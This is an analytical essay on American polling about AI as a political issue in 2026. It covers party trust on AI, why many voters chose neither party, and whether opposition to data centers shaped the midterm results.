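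The change on AI was unusual because the Republicans lost no support. On the other ten issues, their share fell by between 3 and 7 points as the Democrats' share rose. The Democrats also gained more on AI than on any other issue. The Republicans may have had little support left to lose on AI. In April only 18% of adults trusted them more on it, their lowest share on any of the 11 issues, and those people were presumably fairly loyal.

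Distrust of both parties also barely fell as the Democrats gained. "Neither" went from 51% to 49%, well within the margin of error, while "both equally" fell from 11% to 6%. Ipsos surveyed different people each time, so the results cannot show who changed their minds, but most of the net change came from "both equally".

The share of adults who named either party rose by 8 points on AI, from 37% to 45%, compared with 3 points on corruption and 1 point each on crime and the cost of living. It was flat or slightly down on the other seven issues. AI was becoming a little more like an ordinary party issue but was still far from being one.

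The voting figures are consistent with this. In the March NBC poll, voters preferred a Democratic Congress by 6 points but gave the Republicans a nominal one-point lead on AI. In the April Ipsos poll, the Democrats led by 5 points in House races among registered voters and by 1 point on AI among adults. By the fall, the Democrats' leads on the House and on AI were nearly equal, at 12 and 13 points in Quinnipiac's poll and 8 and 7 points in the October Ipsos poll. People who chose a party on AI seem to have chosen the one they already supported or had recently begun to support.

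Ads against preemption from the Democratic group Tomorrow Together cannot have caused the gain, because they began two weeks after Ipsos finished polling. The September warnings and Trump's reply are more plausible causes, but Ipsos did not ask about AI between April and October, so the gain could have come at any time in those months.

### Trump's ratings on AI

Most respondents disapproved of Trump's handling of AI in every poll that asked about it. In the AP-NORC survey, 67% of adults disapproved. Navigator found that 52% disapproved and 33% approved. In *Trump and AI*, the mid-September poll of likely voters, 52% disapproved of his handling of AI policy, 19% approved and 29% were not sure.

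The answer options also affect these ratings. In *Trump and AI*, 29% of likely voters had no opinion, compared with about 15% of Navigator's sample. Among people with an opinion, 73% disapproved in *Trump and AI* and 61% in Navigator's poll. AP-NORC's figure on the same basis must be at least 67%. The three polls therefore differ less than the raw approval figures suggest. Navigator's milder result may partly reflect its timing, just after Trump's summit with technology companies.

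In *Trump and AI*, 61% disapproved of Trump's performance as president, 9 points more than disapproved of his AI policy, so AI was not an especially weak subject for him. Many people who dislike Trump would presumably disapprove of his handling of any subject, whether or not they know what he has done about it. His low rating on AI may therefore be weak evidence of what people want done instead.

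Disapproval of Trump's handling of AI also doesn't necessarily help the Democrats. Someone who disapproves of Trump can still answer "neither" or "both equally" when asked to compare the parties. In AP-NORC's survey, only about 4 in 10 adults chose one party over the other on AI. Even if all of them had chosen the Democrats, about a quarter of adults would have disapproved of Trump's handling of AI without trusting the Democrats more. Because they were split between the parties, the actual share of adults in that group must have been more than 4 in 10.

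Stephanie Stewart, a Utah science teacher whom Ortutay and Sanders interviewed, was one of these people. She was frustrated that Trump opposed regulating AI companies but said, "I don't think the Democrats would do a better job per se." She thought the Democrats might talk about it more, and she was waiting to see either party act.

*Trump and AI* reported that 18% of Republicans disapproved of Trump's AI policy. Many of them must have found the Democrats no more appealing.

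The October Ipsos poll shows a similar gap. Asked who should control the next Congress, 59% of adults chose the Democrats "to act as a check on Trump", but only 26% trusted them more on AI. So at least about a third of adults wanted Democrats to control Congress without trusting them more on AI.

People can also prefer a party on AI while thinking poorly of it. In Quinnipiac's poll, only 22% of voters approved of Democrats in Congress, but 42% thought the party would do better on AI. At least 20% of voters must therefore have picked the Democrats on AI without approving of their work in Congress. These voters were perhaps mostly rejecting the Republicans, and some would probably have chosen "neither" if the poll had offered it.

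Unhappiness with a president does sometimes help the other party on an issue. Beaumont and Sanders (2026), in *Voters favor Democrats on key issues but lack faith in either party*, reported other results from the same AP-NORC survey. Among its 1,766 registered voters, 38% thought the Democrats would be better on the cost of living and 27% the Republicans, whereas adults had been about evenly divided in February. Few people approved of Trump's handling of the cost of living, and here the Democrats clearly benefited. (The February figures cover all adults, so part of the change may come from comparing different groups.)

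Even on the cost of living, the Democrats' benefit was limited. In the April Ipsos poll, 76% of adults disapproved of Trump on the issue, his worst result on any of eight issues, while 33% trusted the Democrats more and another 33% trusted neither party. By October, 38% trusted the Democrats more and 34% still trusted neither party. Beaumont and Sanders also reported that only about 2 in 10 registered voters thought "able to solve important problems" described the Democratic Party very or extremely well, and about as many said so of the Republicans.

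## Why so many voters chose neither party

Voters could have had at least four reasons for telling NBC News that neither party would do a good job on AI. AI may have been too new for either party to have a reputation on it. Voters may have distrusted both parties on everything, or known too little about the parties' positions to choose. Or they may have seen what both parties were doing about AI and disliked it. A party could inform more voters by settling on a clear message and repeating it, but that would not win over people who had heard it and thought the party was too close to the industry.

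### A new issue that neither party owned

Bill McInturff, the Republican pollster who helps run the NBC poll, described AI as "up for grabs". On this reading, voters had no settled view of the parties on AI because neither party had yet given them one, and either could still win the issue.

Earlier surveys support the first half of that. In October 2025, a survey by the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) found that AI was not a polarized issue, though Democrats and Republicans differed in how much they trusted scientists to keep the public's interests in mind. Two months later, Russell and colleagues found that 23% of Americans trusted the Democrats on AI and 25% trusted the Republicans. Most of the rest trusted neither or did not know.

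In *Issue Evolution* (1989), the political scientists Edward Carmines and James Stimson argued that politicians took distinct positions on race first and that voters' views of the parties followed. Voters' views can shift quickly. According to survey figures in Thomas and Mary Edsall's *Chain Reaction* (1991), 23% of Americans in 1962 thought the Democrats were more likely to make sure Black people got fair treatment in jobs and housing, 21% thought the Republicans were, and 56% saw no difference. By late 1964, 60% said the Democrats and 7% the Republicans. Between those surveys, Democratic President Lyndon Johnson had signed the Civil Rights Act, and the Republicans had nominated Barry Goldwater, who voted against it.

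The 1962 figures look a lot like NBC's on AI, but the parties did not take distinct positions in 2026 the way they had in 1964. Trump opposed regulation while some Republican governors fought for it, and the Democrats had no common plan.

Voters in both parties also wanted many of the same things. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reported that similar shares of Democrats and Republicans thought the government should give high priority to keeping AI under human control and protecting workers. The political scientist Donald Stokes used the term "valence issues" for issues on which nearly everyone wants the same outcome. To gain an advantage on one, a party has to convince voters it is more competent, which is hard to show when it is out of government.

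If voters chose neither party mainly because AI was new, more of them should have named one as AI became familiar, and some did. Between December 2025 and October 2026, the share of Americans who put AI among their top five issues for the president and Congress rose from 7% to 21%, according to Navigator Research. Over the same period, the share who trusted one party more on AI rose from 48% to 55% in Navigator's polls, and all of the increase went to the Democrats. If each poll had about 1,000 respondents, the margin of error on that 7-point increase is about 4 points.

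However, the newness of AI as an issue does not explain why 33% of voters said neither party would do a good job. Voters who saw no difference between the parties could have told NBC that both were about the same, and 24% did. People have no reason to expect both parties to handle an issue badly just because it is new, so that pessimism must have had another cause.

### Distrust of both parties on everything

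Many voters may have chosen neither party because they have a low opinion of politicians in general. In an AP-NORC poll of registered voters in late September, 55% thought the Republican Party was unable to solve important problems, and 48% thought the same of the Democrats (Labow 2026, *Few voters see either the Republican Party or the Democratic Party*). Aaron Siever, a former police officer from Virginia, told Beaumont and Sanders, "There's big problems and neither side seems able to fix them."

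The March NBC poll also found widespread cynicism. Fifty-nine percent of voters agreed that the country's economic and political systems were stacked against people like them, which matched the highest figure since NBC News first asked in 1988. Eighty-four percent of the roughly 625 voters asked agreed that the very rich and powerful are above the law.

But neither statement mentions the parties, and many cynical voters still preferred one of them. Since 80% of the same sample named a party on the economy, at least 39% of all voters (59 + 80 − 100) did so while also thinking the system was stacked against them. Edwards-Levy's *A record share of Americans want the government to get more done* reported a similar combination in a CNN poll from the first months of Trump's second term. More than 4 in 10 Americans said neither party could get things done, yet a growing share saw meaningful differences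 between them.

The main objection to this explanation is that general distrust of both parties should have a similar effect on every issue. In the NBC poll, 33% of voters chose "neither good" on AI, compared with between 9% and 17% on the other issues.

NBC's older results support the same conclusion, since people have become much more cynical since 2002 but hardly any more likely to reject both parties on familiar issues. In July 2002, 34% of adults thought the system was stacked against them, and by March 2026 that share had risen by 25 points. Between June 2002 and March 2026, the share answering "neither good" rose only from 9% to 12% on the economy and fell from 18% to 17% on health care.

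General distrust of both parties may still matter more than it appears to in NBC's figures, because people reject both parties more often when "neither" is easier to choose. In the late September AP-NORC poll, 39% of adults trusted neither party on AI, and 27% of registered voters trusted neither on the cost of living. If the two groups are comparable, up to two-thirds of the people who answered "neither" on AI could be people who always answer that way.

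*Who Do Americans Trust* (Harty and Cousens, 2026) reports that trust in both parties fell when Navigator Research added "don't trust either party" to its questions in October 2025. On inflation and the cost of living, trust in the Democrats fell by 12 points and trust in the Republicans by 8. On health care, the drops were 8 and 6 points. This was not an experiment, and a government shutdown that began the same month probably hurt both parties. Still, about a fifth of the public seems to have been ready to reject both parties on the cost of living, a subject that people hear about constantly.

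### Not knowing where the parties stood

The NBC poll does not rule out ignorance as a major reason, even though only 4% of voters said they were not sure about the parties on AI. NBC did not offer "not sure" as an answer, and survey research gives good reason to think that people without an opinion will often pick one of the answers they are offered.

The classic work is *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964) by the political scientist Philip Converse, who used interviews with the same Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960. Many people changed sides between interviews on whether the government should leave electric power and housing to private business. If they had been changing their minds gradually, their 1958 answers should have predicted their 1960 answers better than their 1956 answers did, but both predicted them about equally well. Converse concluded that a small group had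 firm views and most of the others were answering more or less at random.

People will even give opinions on things that do not exist. For *Pseudo-Opinions on Public Affairs* (1980), George Bishop and colleagues asked Cincinnati-area residents about a fictitious "Public Affairs Act", and about a third took a position on it. Far fewer did when interviewers first asked whether they had an opinion.

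In *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response* (1975), Christopher Achen disputed Converse's conclusion, arguing that much of the instability came from vague questions, which the same person could reasonably understand differently each time. This objection also applies to the NBC poll, because the phrase "dealing with artificial intelligence" is vague.

In *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992), John Zaller took a position between these two accounts. He argued that most people have half-remembered, often conflicting ideas about an issue and answer from whichever ones come to mind during the interview. A voter asked about the parties on health care may remember a fight over insurance subsidies. But many voters asked about the parties on AI would remember nothing about either party's record and would have only their general opinion of politicians to go on. Earlier in the NBC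 interview, voters had rated both parties, and just over half had rated each one negatively.

If Zaller is right, distrust of politicians affects people's answers most on issues where they have little else to go on. This may explain how general distrust could lead 12% of voters to choose neither party on the economy and 33% of the same group to do so on AI. The gap between the issues would then be a weaker objection to the general distrust explanation than it first appears.

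Polls also provide direct evidence that people knew little about where the parties stood. In September, Boudreau found that just 19% of Americans thought Trump and congressional Republicans were focused on AI, and 13% thought congressional Democrats were. That same month, while Trump was publicly rejecting calls for a slowdown, *Trump and AI* found that 55% of likely voters thought he put innovation ahead of safety, 13% thought he put safety first and 32% were not sure. The Democrats' position was probably harder to identify, since they had no president to speak for them and disagreed among themselves.

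In October, 83% of Americans told Navigator Research that they were hearing news about AI. But people don't learn what either party would do about it from news about new models, layoffs or cyberattacks.

Most of the voters who named neither party on AI said they followed public affairs closely. In the NBC poll, 72% of all voters said they did, and only 39% named a party on AI. The 61% who named no party must therefore include at least 33% of all voters who said they followed public affairs closely. People tend to overstate how closely they follow the news, so the true figure may be lower. Some of these voters probably knew enough to see that neither party had a consistent position.

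### Rejecting what both parties were doing

Voters who did know the parties' records had reasons to be unhappy with both. In October, two-thirds of Americans wanted more regulation of AI, but Trump was telling companies to regulate themselves, and the Democrats could not agree on a plan. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that even 53% of Republicans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, although their party controlled Congress and the White House.

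Many people also thought the AI industry had too much power. According to Navigator Research's *Americans are Concerned by AI, But Still Use It* (2026), 65% of people in battleground congressional districts viewed AI companies unfavorably in July. In April, when Navigator asked Americans to pick up to three industries with too much influence over US politics, 34% picked tech and AI companies, behind only oil and gas companies at 40%. Navigator concluded that the public wanted lawmakers to rein in AI but did not trust either party to do it.

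In October, Navigator asked people whom they trusted to regulate AI and let them choose up to three answers. Independent experts outside government and the industry came first, at 48%. A new federal agency got 33% and AI companies got 21%. People may have answered this way because they thought politicians and companies were too close to each other, or because they thought AI was too technical for politicians.

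The views of the parties' own supporters are some of the best evidence that the problem went beyond ordinary cynicism. In the late September AP-NORC poll, only about half of Republicans and half of Democrats thought their own party was better equipped to handle AI, and roughly 3 in 10 in each party said neither was, according to Ortutay and Sanders. Overall, 39% of adults said neither. If party supporters were about 80% of adults, they accounted for about 24 of those 39 percentage points (0.80 × 30), so most of the "neither" answers came from them and not from independents, who often reject both parties. Independents were still much likelier to answer "neither", since the other 15 points would have come from 20% of adults, or about three-quarters of that group.

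A Republican who wanted strict rules could have said "neither" because of Trump's policy, but more Republicans seem to have lacked a clear view of that policy than rejected it. In *Trump and AI*, more than twice as many Republicans were unsure about Trump's AI policy as disapproved of it. A Democrat could have said "neither" because the Democratic Party had no clear policy. The survey had no question about that party's policy, so there is no comparable figure for Democrats.

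The claim that voters thought both parties were too close to the industry has less support. In Navigator's April survey, 23% thought tech and AI companies had too much influence over Trump, which is a reason to reject the Republicans but not the Democrats. The AI super PACs supported candidates in both parties, but most of the reporting on their spending came after the March NBC poll. As late as October, 65% of Americans were unfamiliar with OpenAI's Sam Altman and 83% with Anthropic's Dario Amodei. People can resent an industry without knowing who runs it, but they would need to know something about its political connections to blame both parties for them.

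Individual voters may also combine these reasons, and an interviewer would record them all as "neither". Stephanie Stewart, the Utah teacher who doubted that the Democrats would do better than Trump on AI, complained specifically that his policy let companies "do whatever they want". Her complaint about the Democrats was more general: "Anyone back in Washington is weak on doing anything for anyone but themselves."

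### How a survey could separate the explanations

Most of these explanations can be true together. If neither party has a reputation on AI, voters will know little about their positions, and those who know little may answer based on a general distrust of politicians. The same voter is unlikely both to know too little to judge the parties and to have judged them on their records, but each could be true of different voters. The evidence fits best if most "neither good" answers came from voters who knew little about the parties' positions and distrusted politicians in general, while a smaller group objected to what both parties were doing.

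Hart Research and Public Opinion Strategies could test part of this with their existing interviews. They asked the same voters how closely they followed public affairs, whether they had recently used AI, and whether the system was stacked against them. If "neither good" was most common among people who did not follow politics, that would point to ignorance. If it was most common among those who followed it closely, a considered judgment would be more likely. If it was much more common among those who thought the system was stacked against them, general distrust probably played a large part.

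A new poll could go further by randomly splitting its sample. Half would hear NBC's question as it stood, and the other half would hear it with one more answer, "I don't know enough about what the parties would do." The drop in "neither good" from the first half to the second would give an estimate of how many people had chosen it for lack of information. With 500 voters in each half, the margin of error on a drop from 33% to 23% is:

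1.96 × √((0.33 × 0.67 + 0.23 × 0.77) ÷ 500) = 0.055, or about 5.5 points.

A drop that large would therefore be easy to detect with NBC's usual sample size, even after allowing for weighting. But the estimate would probably be a little too high, because Jon Krosnick and colleagues found in *The Impact of "No Opinion" Response Options on Data Quality* (2002) that such options also attract people who have views but would rather not make the effort to work out an answer.

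A pollster could test whether information would change people's minds by describing each party's record to a random half of the sample before asking the question. If fewer people in that half answered "neither good," the parties would mainly have a communication problem. If as many or more did, people would seem to dislike what they had just heard. A fair description would be difficult to write because it would have to include the disagreements among each party's politicians in 2026.

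The pollster could also ask about another subject that voters rarely think about and that has no unpopular industry behind it, such as air traffic control. If a similar share answered "neither good", that would suggest people answer this way about any unfamiliar subject, while a much lower share would mean that something about AI itself was putting them off. The cheapest addition would be to ask everyone who answered "neither good" to explain why in their own words.

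## What the midterm results showed about AI as an issue

Democrats won more seats than they needed for a majority in both chambers of Congress on November 3. By December 3 they had 260 House seats and the Republicans had 173 (Commander 2026, *Democrats flip House seat, expand largest majority in over 30 years*). Runoffs on December 12 will settle the last two seats, both in Louisiana (Skinner 2026, *Democrats may still win 3 more House seats*). Democrats won 215 House seats in 2024, so they have gained at least 45.

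Democrats will also hold 56 of the 100 Senate seats, up from 47. That majority prevents Republicans from overriding state AI laws through budget reconciliation. Democrats are still four senators short of the 60 needed for an ordinary bill on AI, and Trump could veto it anyway. ABC News' *Democrats clinch a historic House majority of at least 258 seats* (2026), an Associated Press report, attributed voters' discontent with Trump to high prices, the Iran war and corruption.

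The margins were so large that AI would have had to decide at least 43 House races to give Democrats the House, and at least six Senate races to give them the Senate. Hardly anyone claimed that it did. People argued after the election about whether AI, and data centers in particular, added votes to a victory that Democrats would probably have won anyway.

### What voters told the exit polls

Exit polls suggest that the issue mattered to voters. AI data centers were "a major factor for over half of voters", though "not the most crucial issue", according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). In *Data Center Doldrums* (2026), Alex Lundry, who ran an online tracker of data center ballot measures, reported that 23% of voters in NBC's exit poll called AI and data centers a crucial factor in their vote for Congress and 33% called them a major one, or 56% in all.

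Opposition to data centers was even stronger, with 76% of voters in both the NBC and CBS exit polls opposing one in their community. The networks have usually shared their exit polling, so both figures may come from the same interviews. CBS found opposition among 87% of Democrats, 78% of independents and 62% of Republicans.

The AP Voter Poll surveyed about 80,000 voters in all 50 states, according to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026). It too found about three-quarters opposed, with majorities against in both Republican and Democratic states.

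Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) overstated the result when it described the 56% as a majority of voters for whom data centers were "a top issue". In the same NBC exit poll, 90% of voters called government corruption a crucial or major factor, 89% the cost of living, 74% the war in Iran and 73% immigration enforcement. With the 56% for AI and data centers, those shares add up to 382%, so the average voter gave one of the top two ratings to almost four of these five issues. Because voters rated so many issues this highly, the 56% shows that they cared about data centers but is weak evidence of how data centers compared with other issues.

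### The local ballot measures

Voters in ten states also voted directly on data center policy through local measures. Bonatesta (2026), in *Voters favored limiting data center development*, counted 41 such contests for the election reference site Ballotpedia. The side that wanted to limit development won 40 of them.

Voters approved 27 measures that restricted data centers or expressed opposition to them, including five full bans and twelve partial ones. They rejected 13 proposals that would have supported or eased construction. Ohio had 21 of the contests and Illinois had seven, according to *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026).

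Lundry used a slightly broader count of 47 measures. The restrictive side won 46 of them, with 73% of about 260,000 votes. The exception in both counts was the town of Harwood, North Dakota, where about three-quarters of the 430 voters rejected a rule that would have required an outside review and a public hearing for large industrial projects. The rule also covered developments other than data centers, so its defeat was hardly a vote in favor of them.

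The results in Wilmington, Ohio, suggest that opposition to data centers did not depend on a pending project. The city council had rezoned about 546 acres for data centers in February, and residents gathered enough signatures to put the rezonings on the ballot. The developer's deal reportedly collapsed over the summer, but voters still overturned all four rezonings, by about 80%.

But these places were not a random sample of the country, since a town is more likely to vote on data centers if its residents are already angry about one. The 260,000 votes were also well under 1% of those cast nationally. The exit polls are a better guide to how widespread the opposition was, but the ballot measures show that people acted on it when they had the chance.

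Voters also supported data center restrictions regardless of party. The Stanford law professor Nathaniel Persily said of the places that passed them that "you don't see much of a difference between Democrats and Republicans", as Mills reported. The measures are therefore weak evidence that data centers helped Democrats. A Republican in Ohio could vote both to ban data centers and for a Republican senator, and many presumably did.

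The wording of the measures also mattered. In Lundry's count, the restrictive side averaged 81% on advisory questions about whether people wanted data centers at all. It averaged 51% on five measures that did not mention data centers and only changed local procedures, such as by requiring a citywide vote on big developments.

Distance had a similar effect in a Stockton University poll of New Jersey voters. They split 40% to 40% on data centers nationally, but 52% opposed them in New Jersey and 65% opposed them in their own town. If people mainly objected to AI, location should not have mattered so much. Much of the opposition voters expressed on November 3 seems to have been to having a large data center nearby.

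### The Climate Power poll

The best polling result for Democrats came from Hart Research, one of the two firms behind the NBC News poll. After the election, it found that voters in battleground districts gave Democrats a 21-point advantage on AI data centers, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (2026). Those voters thought, by 56% to 20%, that Trump and his party put data centers ahead of the public. In September, Quinnipiac had found a smaller Democratic lead of 13 points on AI itself.

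The advocacy group Climate Power released the results and presumably paid for the poll. The Sierra Club, the League of Conservation Voters and the Center for American Progress Action Fund founded the group, which spent the summer telling candidates how to talk about data centers, according to Axios' *Democrats see pollution as next data center battle line* (2026). Axios' *Climate group presses Dems to seize on data center backlash* (2026) reported that Climate Power sent a memo in August to the Democrats' national, House, Senate and governors' committees. The group therefore had an interest in showing that its advice had worked.

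That is a reason for caution, though not for dismissing the number. Hart is an established pollster, and ad spending makes the direction of the result plausible. Climate Power cited figures from the ad-tracking firm AdImpact showing $311 million in spending on ads that mentioned AI data centers, across 137 races in 42 states. Democrats accounted for $234 million of it and Republicans for $71 million, so voters could well have come to associate the issue with Democrats.

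Climate Power also said that in August neither party had an edge on the issue. The gain since then is weaker evidence that its advice worked, because Democrats were gaining on most other issues too, and people who answered after November 3 knew which party had won. The 21-point figure does not show how many voters named neither party.

### How few voters named AI as their main issue

The case that AI mattered little to voters rests on surveys that asked them to choose among issues. Brent Buchanan, whose Republican firm Cygnal polled voters after the election, said that AI was "literally the bottom option at one percent of what drove their vote". In NBC's October poll, 3% named AI data centers as the most important issue facing the country, according to Reason. In a national TrueDot poll of 1,952 registered voters dated October 29, 3% named data centers as the most important issue in their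 vote, which placed data centers 14th out of 15 issues.

OpenAI paid for the TrueDot poll and had an obvious reason to welcome a low number, but its sponsorship probably doesn't explain the 3% result. NBC's bipartisan pair of pollsters got the same figure, and Cygnal got a lower one.

In the AP Voter Poll, about 1 in 4 voters called AI data centers "crucial" to their vote, well below the shares who said so of government corruption or the cost of living. CBS News (2026) found that people who thought the economy was bad voted for Democrats, and that most voters, as in 2024, said inflation had caused them hardship.

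The table lists the results by question wording. NBC's exit poll combined AI and data centers in one item, Cygnal offered AI as an option, and the others asked about data centers.

| Survey | What voters said | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|
| TrueDot, first half of sample | Candidates' positions influenced their vote "a lot" or "some" | 57 |
| NBC exit poll | Crucial or major factor | 56 |
| TrueDot, second half of sample | Candidates' positions influenced their vote, after a yes-or-no question | 33 |
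| AP Voter Poll | Crucial | about 25 |
| NBC exit poll | Crucial factor | 23 |
| NBC poll, October | Most important issue facing the country | 3 |
| TrueDot | Most important issue in their vote | 3 |
| Cygnal | What drove their vote | 1 |

### How both sets of numbers can be right

The two TrueDot figures come from an experiment that split the sample at random. TrueDot asked one half how much candidates' positions on data centers had influenced their vote. It first asked the other half whether those positions had influenced their vote at all, and asked how much only if they said yes. In the first half, 57% reported an influence, compared with 33% in the second.

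With about 976 people in each half, the margin of error on that 24-point gap is:

1.96 × √((0.57 × 0.43 + 0.33 × 0.67) ÷ 976) = 0.043, or about 4 points.

The wording almost certainly caused most of the gap. A question that begins with "how much" suggests the issue had some influence, so many people who would have said "none" if offered an easy way to do so will say "some" instead. The exit polls' ratings probably have a similar problem. Even so, a third of voters reported an influence when TrueDot made it easy to deny one, which is a lot for an issue that barely came up in the 2024 campaign.

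Questions about the single most important issue have the opposite fault, since they record only a voter's first choice. In NBC's exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor, and 89% said the same of the cost of living. At least 45% (56 + 89 − 100) must therefore have said both, or at least four-fifths of those who rated AI and data centers highly. Most voters who said both would presumably have named the cost of living if they could pick only one issue.

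For many of those voters, the two issues were hard to separate. When TrueDot asked what worried people about data centers, higher electricity bills came first at 23%, ahead of harms from AI (15%), strain on the power grid (15%) and water use (13%). In a University of Houston poll, 76% of Texas voters expected a new data center nearby to raise their power bills. Someone who voted against a data center's supporters because of the power bill could truthfully tell a pollster that prices were their main issue.

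Reason uses this overlap to argue that data centers mattered more than the 3% suggests, because anger about them fed a wider anger about prices. Lundry uses it to argue that 2026 was an affordability election and that "data centers were the part of it voters could see". The two arguments are closer than their headlines make them sound. In both, voters worried about bills and blamed data centers for some of the increase. Either argument could hold even if voters had no opinion about how the government should regulate AI models.

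### Whether data centers changed votes

CBS News (2026) said that opposition to data centers "benefited Democratic candidates", since most people who opposed one in their community voted Democratic. In Ohio, it found that opponents of local data centers voted for Sherrod Brown, the Democrat who called Senator Jon Husted "the face of data centers in Ohio" and went on to beat him by about five points.

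But party loyalty alone would produce this pattern. Suppose that 35% of voters were Democrats, 30% independents and 35% Republicans. The shares opposed in each group then give an overall figure of:

(0.35 × 87) + (0.30 × 78) + (0.35 × 62) = 75.6%,

which is close to the actual 76%. Suppose also that Democratic candidates won 95% of Democrats, 55% of independents and 5% of Republicans, and that nobody's view of data centers had any effect on their vote. Democrats would still have won 57% of the people who opposed a local data center and only 35% of everyone else. (These vote shares are made up for illustration, but any realistic ones give a similar result.)

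Republican voters are the clearest evidence that opposition often did not change votes. 62% of them opposed a data center in their area, and CBS noted that they "predominantly voted for Republican candidates". If 90% of Republicans voted for their own party, then at least 52% of all Republicans (62 + 90 − 100) both opposed a local data center and voted Republican. Some of them may have had a Republican candidate who also opposed data centers, so they faced no conflict.

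Survey researchers at the University of Massachusetts made a more careful case for an effect in TPM's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026). They suggested that Republicans' connections with an unpopular AI industry "may have contributed" to their losses, which is a weaker claim than the headline's. In their August survey of 1,000 adults, 65% opposed a data center in their community, including 52% of Republicans. An August survey can show that the issue might have won over some Republicans, but not how they would have voted without it.

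Other attempts to find an effect used the election results. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) scored every member of Congress on AI and found that 13 of the first 15 House Republicans to lose were AI "boosters". This would suggest that AI hurt them if boosters were rarer among the Republicans who kept their seats, but Newsweek gave no such comparison. The average Republican in Congress leaned toward the booster side on data centers, so many of the defeated Republicans would be boosters whatever voters thought of AI.

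(Two of the 15, Rob Bresnahan and Derrick Van Orden, were targets of the Democratic ads about blocking state AI laws. Both were in competitive districts in a terrible year for Republicans, so their defeats say little about the ads.)

However, Reason acknowledged that Democrats who featured data centers in their ads tended to do worse than Democrats who didn't. It suggested that Republicans had turned against data centers too, leaving Democrats with less of a contrast to draw. Another possibility is that Democrats ran these ads in harder races, where they would have done worse anyway. Without an adjustment for how Republican each district was, neither this comparison nor the defeats of boosters can show whether the ads worked.

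Campaign professionals also disagreed. In August, a memo from the Republicans' Senate campaign committee, which was trying to get Husted reelected, reportedly called data centers "the anchor hanging around Husted's neck". But just before the election, operatives from both parties told the New York Post that messages against data centers were performing poorly.

The governors' races are consistent with either account. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) reported that Democrats with hard-line positions on data centers ended long periods of Republican control in Texas, Ohio and Georgia. But Democrats also won in many other places.

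A small effect could still have decided a close race. In Minnesota's 1st congressional district, Democrat Jake Johnson put up billboards reading "We need lower prices, not data centers". He beat the Republican incumbent by 317 votes out of about 326,000, so 159 people switching sides would have changed the result. Data centers may well have moved that many voters, but so may the weather or many other issues, and nobody can say which of them won Johnson the seat.

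Exit pollsters interview each voter only once, so their data can't show whether people who came to oppose data centers also moved toward the Democrats. A pollster could test this by interviewing the same voters in spring and after the election, then checking whether those who came to oppose data centers moved toward the Democrats more than similar voters who did not. Researchers could also compare the swing in towns facing a proposed data center with the swing in otherwise similar towns.

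### Trust in the parties on AI itself

No pollster appears to have asked voters after the election which party they trusted on AI itself. The Hart question about data centers came closest, but it is a poor substitute because many people evidently did not mind AI much but did not want a data center nearby. In the March NBC poll, 46% of voters had a negative view of AI, while 76% of voters in November opposed a data center in their community. Among Republicans, the figures were 33% and 62%.

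Voters could also choose between the parties much more easily on data centers than on other AI issues. They could see whether a candidate wanted to stop a project, and in most of the country the Democrat was more likely to want that. It was harder to tell which party would do better at testing dangerous models or helping people who lose their jobs to AI.

Cygnal asked which industries Democrats should crack down on now that they had won. Buchanan said in the discussion Mills covered that voters put AI companies and data centers alongside health insurers and drug companies. TrueDot found something similar just before the election, when 10% of respondents chose data centers as a priority for Washington in 2027, while 3% called them the most important issue in their vote. The economy got 38% and grocery costs got 27%.

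More people wanted action on AI and data centers than voted because of those issues, but they did not necessarily expect Democrats to do it well. In the October Ipsos poll, the last before the election to offer "neither" as an answer on AI, 49% of adults trusted neither party.
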